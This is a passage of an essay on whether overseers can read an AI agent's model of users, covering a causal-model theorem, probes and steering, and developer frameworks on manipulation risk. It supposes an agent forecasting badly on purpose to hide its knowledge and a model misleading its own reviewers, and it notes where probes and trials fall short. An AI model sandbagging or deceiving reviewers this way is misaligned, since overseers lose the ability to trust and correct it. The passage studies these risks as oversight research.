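The agent should forecast a yes once this is above one half. If it switches from no to yes when q reaches 2/7, or about 29%, its belief r must be 30%. The experimenters have learned the number without asking for it. Richens and Everitt's proof works in a similar way, by finding the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches, and then calculating the causal structure and probabilities from these switching points. The theorem requires the following:

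- The agent chooses well after every *local* change to its environment, meaning one that sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after random mixtures of such changes.
- The observers know what the agent is trying to maximise.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that its success depends on.

Under these conditions, an optimal agent's choices determine the causal model exactly, apart from rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent is slightly less than optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

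The last condition excludes persuasion. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to hold without it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, reports a result of this kind. In the meantime, overseers could use the agent as a forecaster, as in the case above, where its answer doesn't affect Ana.

But the overseers would then depend on the agent's cooperation. An agent that wanted to hide what it knows about Ana could forecast badly on purpose, and the overseers would infer a false model from its choices. They could detect this for messages she has already received, because they know how she responded, but not for new messages, which are the ones they most need to know about.

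### Probes and steering

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain a causal model, but not where to find that model in a neural network. Researchers look for such information in two main ways. They can train a *probe*, a simple program that detects something, such as whether a statement is true, from the network's internal activity. They can also use *steering*, which means changing that activity to see whether the network's output changes too. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment that used both. A small language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match.

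Recent studies of larger models show that representations of people are harder to extract than representations of game boards. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) finds that language models represent a user's *communicative intent* (what she means, as opposed to what she literally writes) more reliably than they act on it. The study tested its probe on phrasings left out of training and compared it with a simple baseline based on word counts, which makes it less likely that the probe merely recognises certain wordings. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where current methods could not use near-perfect internal representations to correct models' errors. So even if a probe found an accurate description of Ana inside an agent, overseers would still have to show that the agent uses it when choosing messages.

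A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent or unimportant, either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the patterns of activity that work best for probing and for steering in three language models. Given a true statement and a false one, one simple pattern in Google's Gemma would rank them correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But steering with the same pattern changed the model's behaviour. Overseers who searched only with probes might therefore dismiss a pattern that affects what the agent writes.

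To forecast influence, overseers would need to find the agent's estimate of P(Y | do(m)), which is how the user would be likely to respond if the agent sent her message m, even if it never does. The agent's estimate of her intent or mood would not be enough. An agent might compute P(Y | do(m)) only for the few messages it considers, or it might never compute it and instead choose messages by habits learned in training. The robot hand got approval through such habits, and its network need not have contained any prediction about people that overseers could read.

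A perfect reading would help most in predicting which message the agent will choose, because the agent acts on its beliefs whether or not they are right. It would help predict Ana's response only as far as the agent's model of her is accurate. Even a perfect reading would not show the limits of what other messages could do, because those include messages the agent has not yet considered.

### How developers and regulators assess manipulation

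AI developers assess manipulation mainly through experiments and rules, without reading a model's beliefs about people. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a *critical capability level*, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company was concerned about models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

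Under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level, and sets an *alert threshold* meant to give warning before a model reaches it. Before publicly releasing a model that has reached the manipulation level, Google must judge that its precautions have made the remaining risk acceptable, and it supports that judgement with a safety case.

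Google's framework classes manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone uses the model to harm others. A model that misled its own reviewers without such a user would not fit this definition. The framework covers misalignment separately, including a level for stealth and situational awareness. The requirement to reduce misuse risk applies only to external release, but reviewers may read a model's outputs for months before then. In April, Google added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for manipulation.

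The evidence comes largely from trials like those of Akbulut and colleagues. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the manipulation level as exploratory and says that it measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well this works. These trials randomly assign people to the conditions they compare, so they can estimate causal effects without a causal model of anyone. This is an advantage because errors in such a model can't affect the result. But a trial measures only the effects of the messages the model happened to send to participants, so it can't put an upper limit on the effects of other messages.

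OpenAI moved in the opposite direction from Google. An early version of its safety framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, tracks three areas and leaves out persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also leaves persuasion off its list of further areas for research. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on their use in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected to the removal.

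Misuse investigations may catch a propaganda campaign, but they are badly suited to protecting the reviewers who approve a model. If the model has misled them, nobody has broken a usage rule, and the reviewers may not know there is anything to investigate.

Regulation has since brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, covers harmful manipulation, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists the same four risks. Developers must assess a listed risk, but listing it doesn't enable anyone to predict how a particular person will respond to a model.

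Developers could fairly easily extend their trials to reviewers. A company could instruct a model to get reports with known, harmless flaws past the company's reviewers. It could then randomly assign each reviewer to read either these reports or reports with the same flaws from a model without that instruction. The difference in approval rates would estimate how much the model can increase the reviewers' errors by trying. Recording which reviewers approved which flaws would also show how much their errors overlap when a model is looking for their weaknesses. This overlap may be much greater than on ordinary reports.
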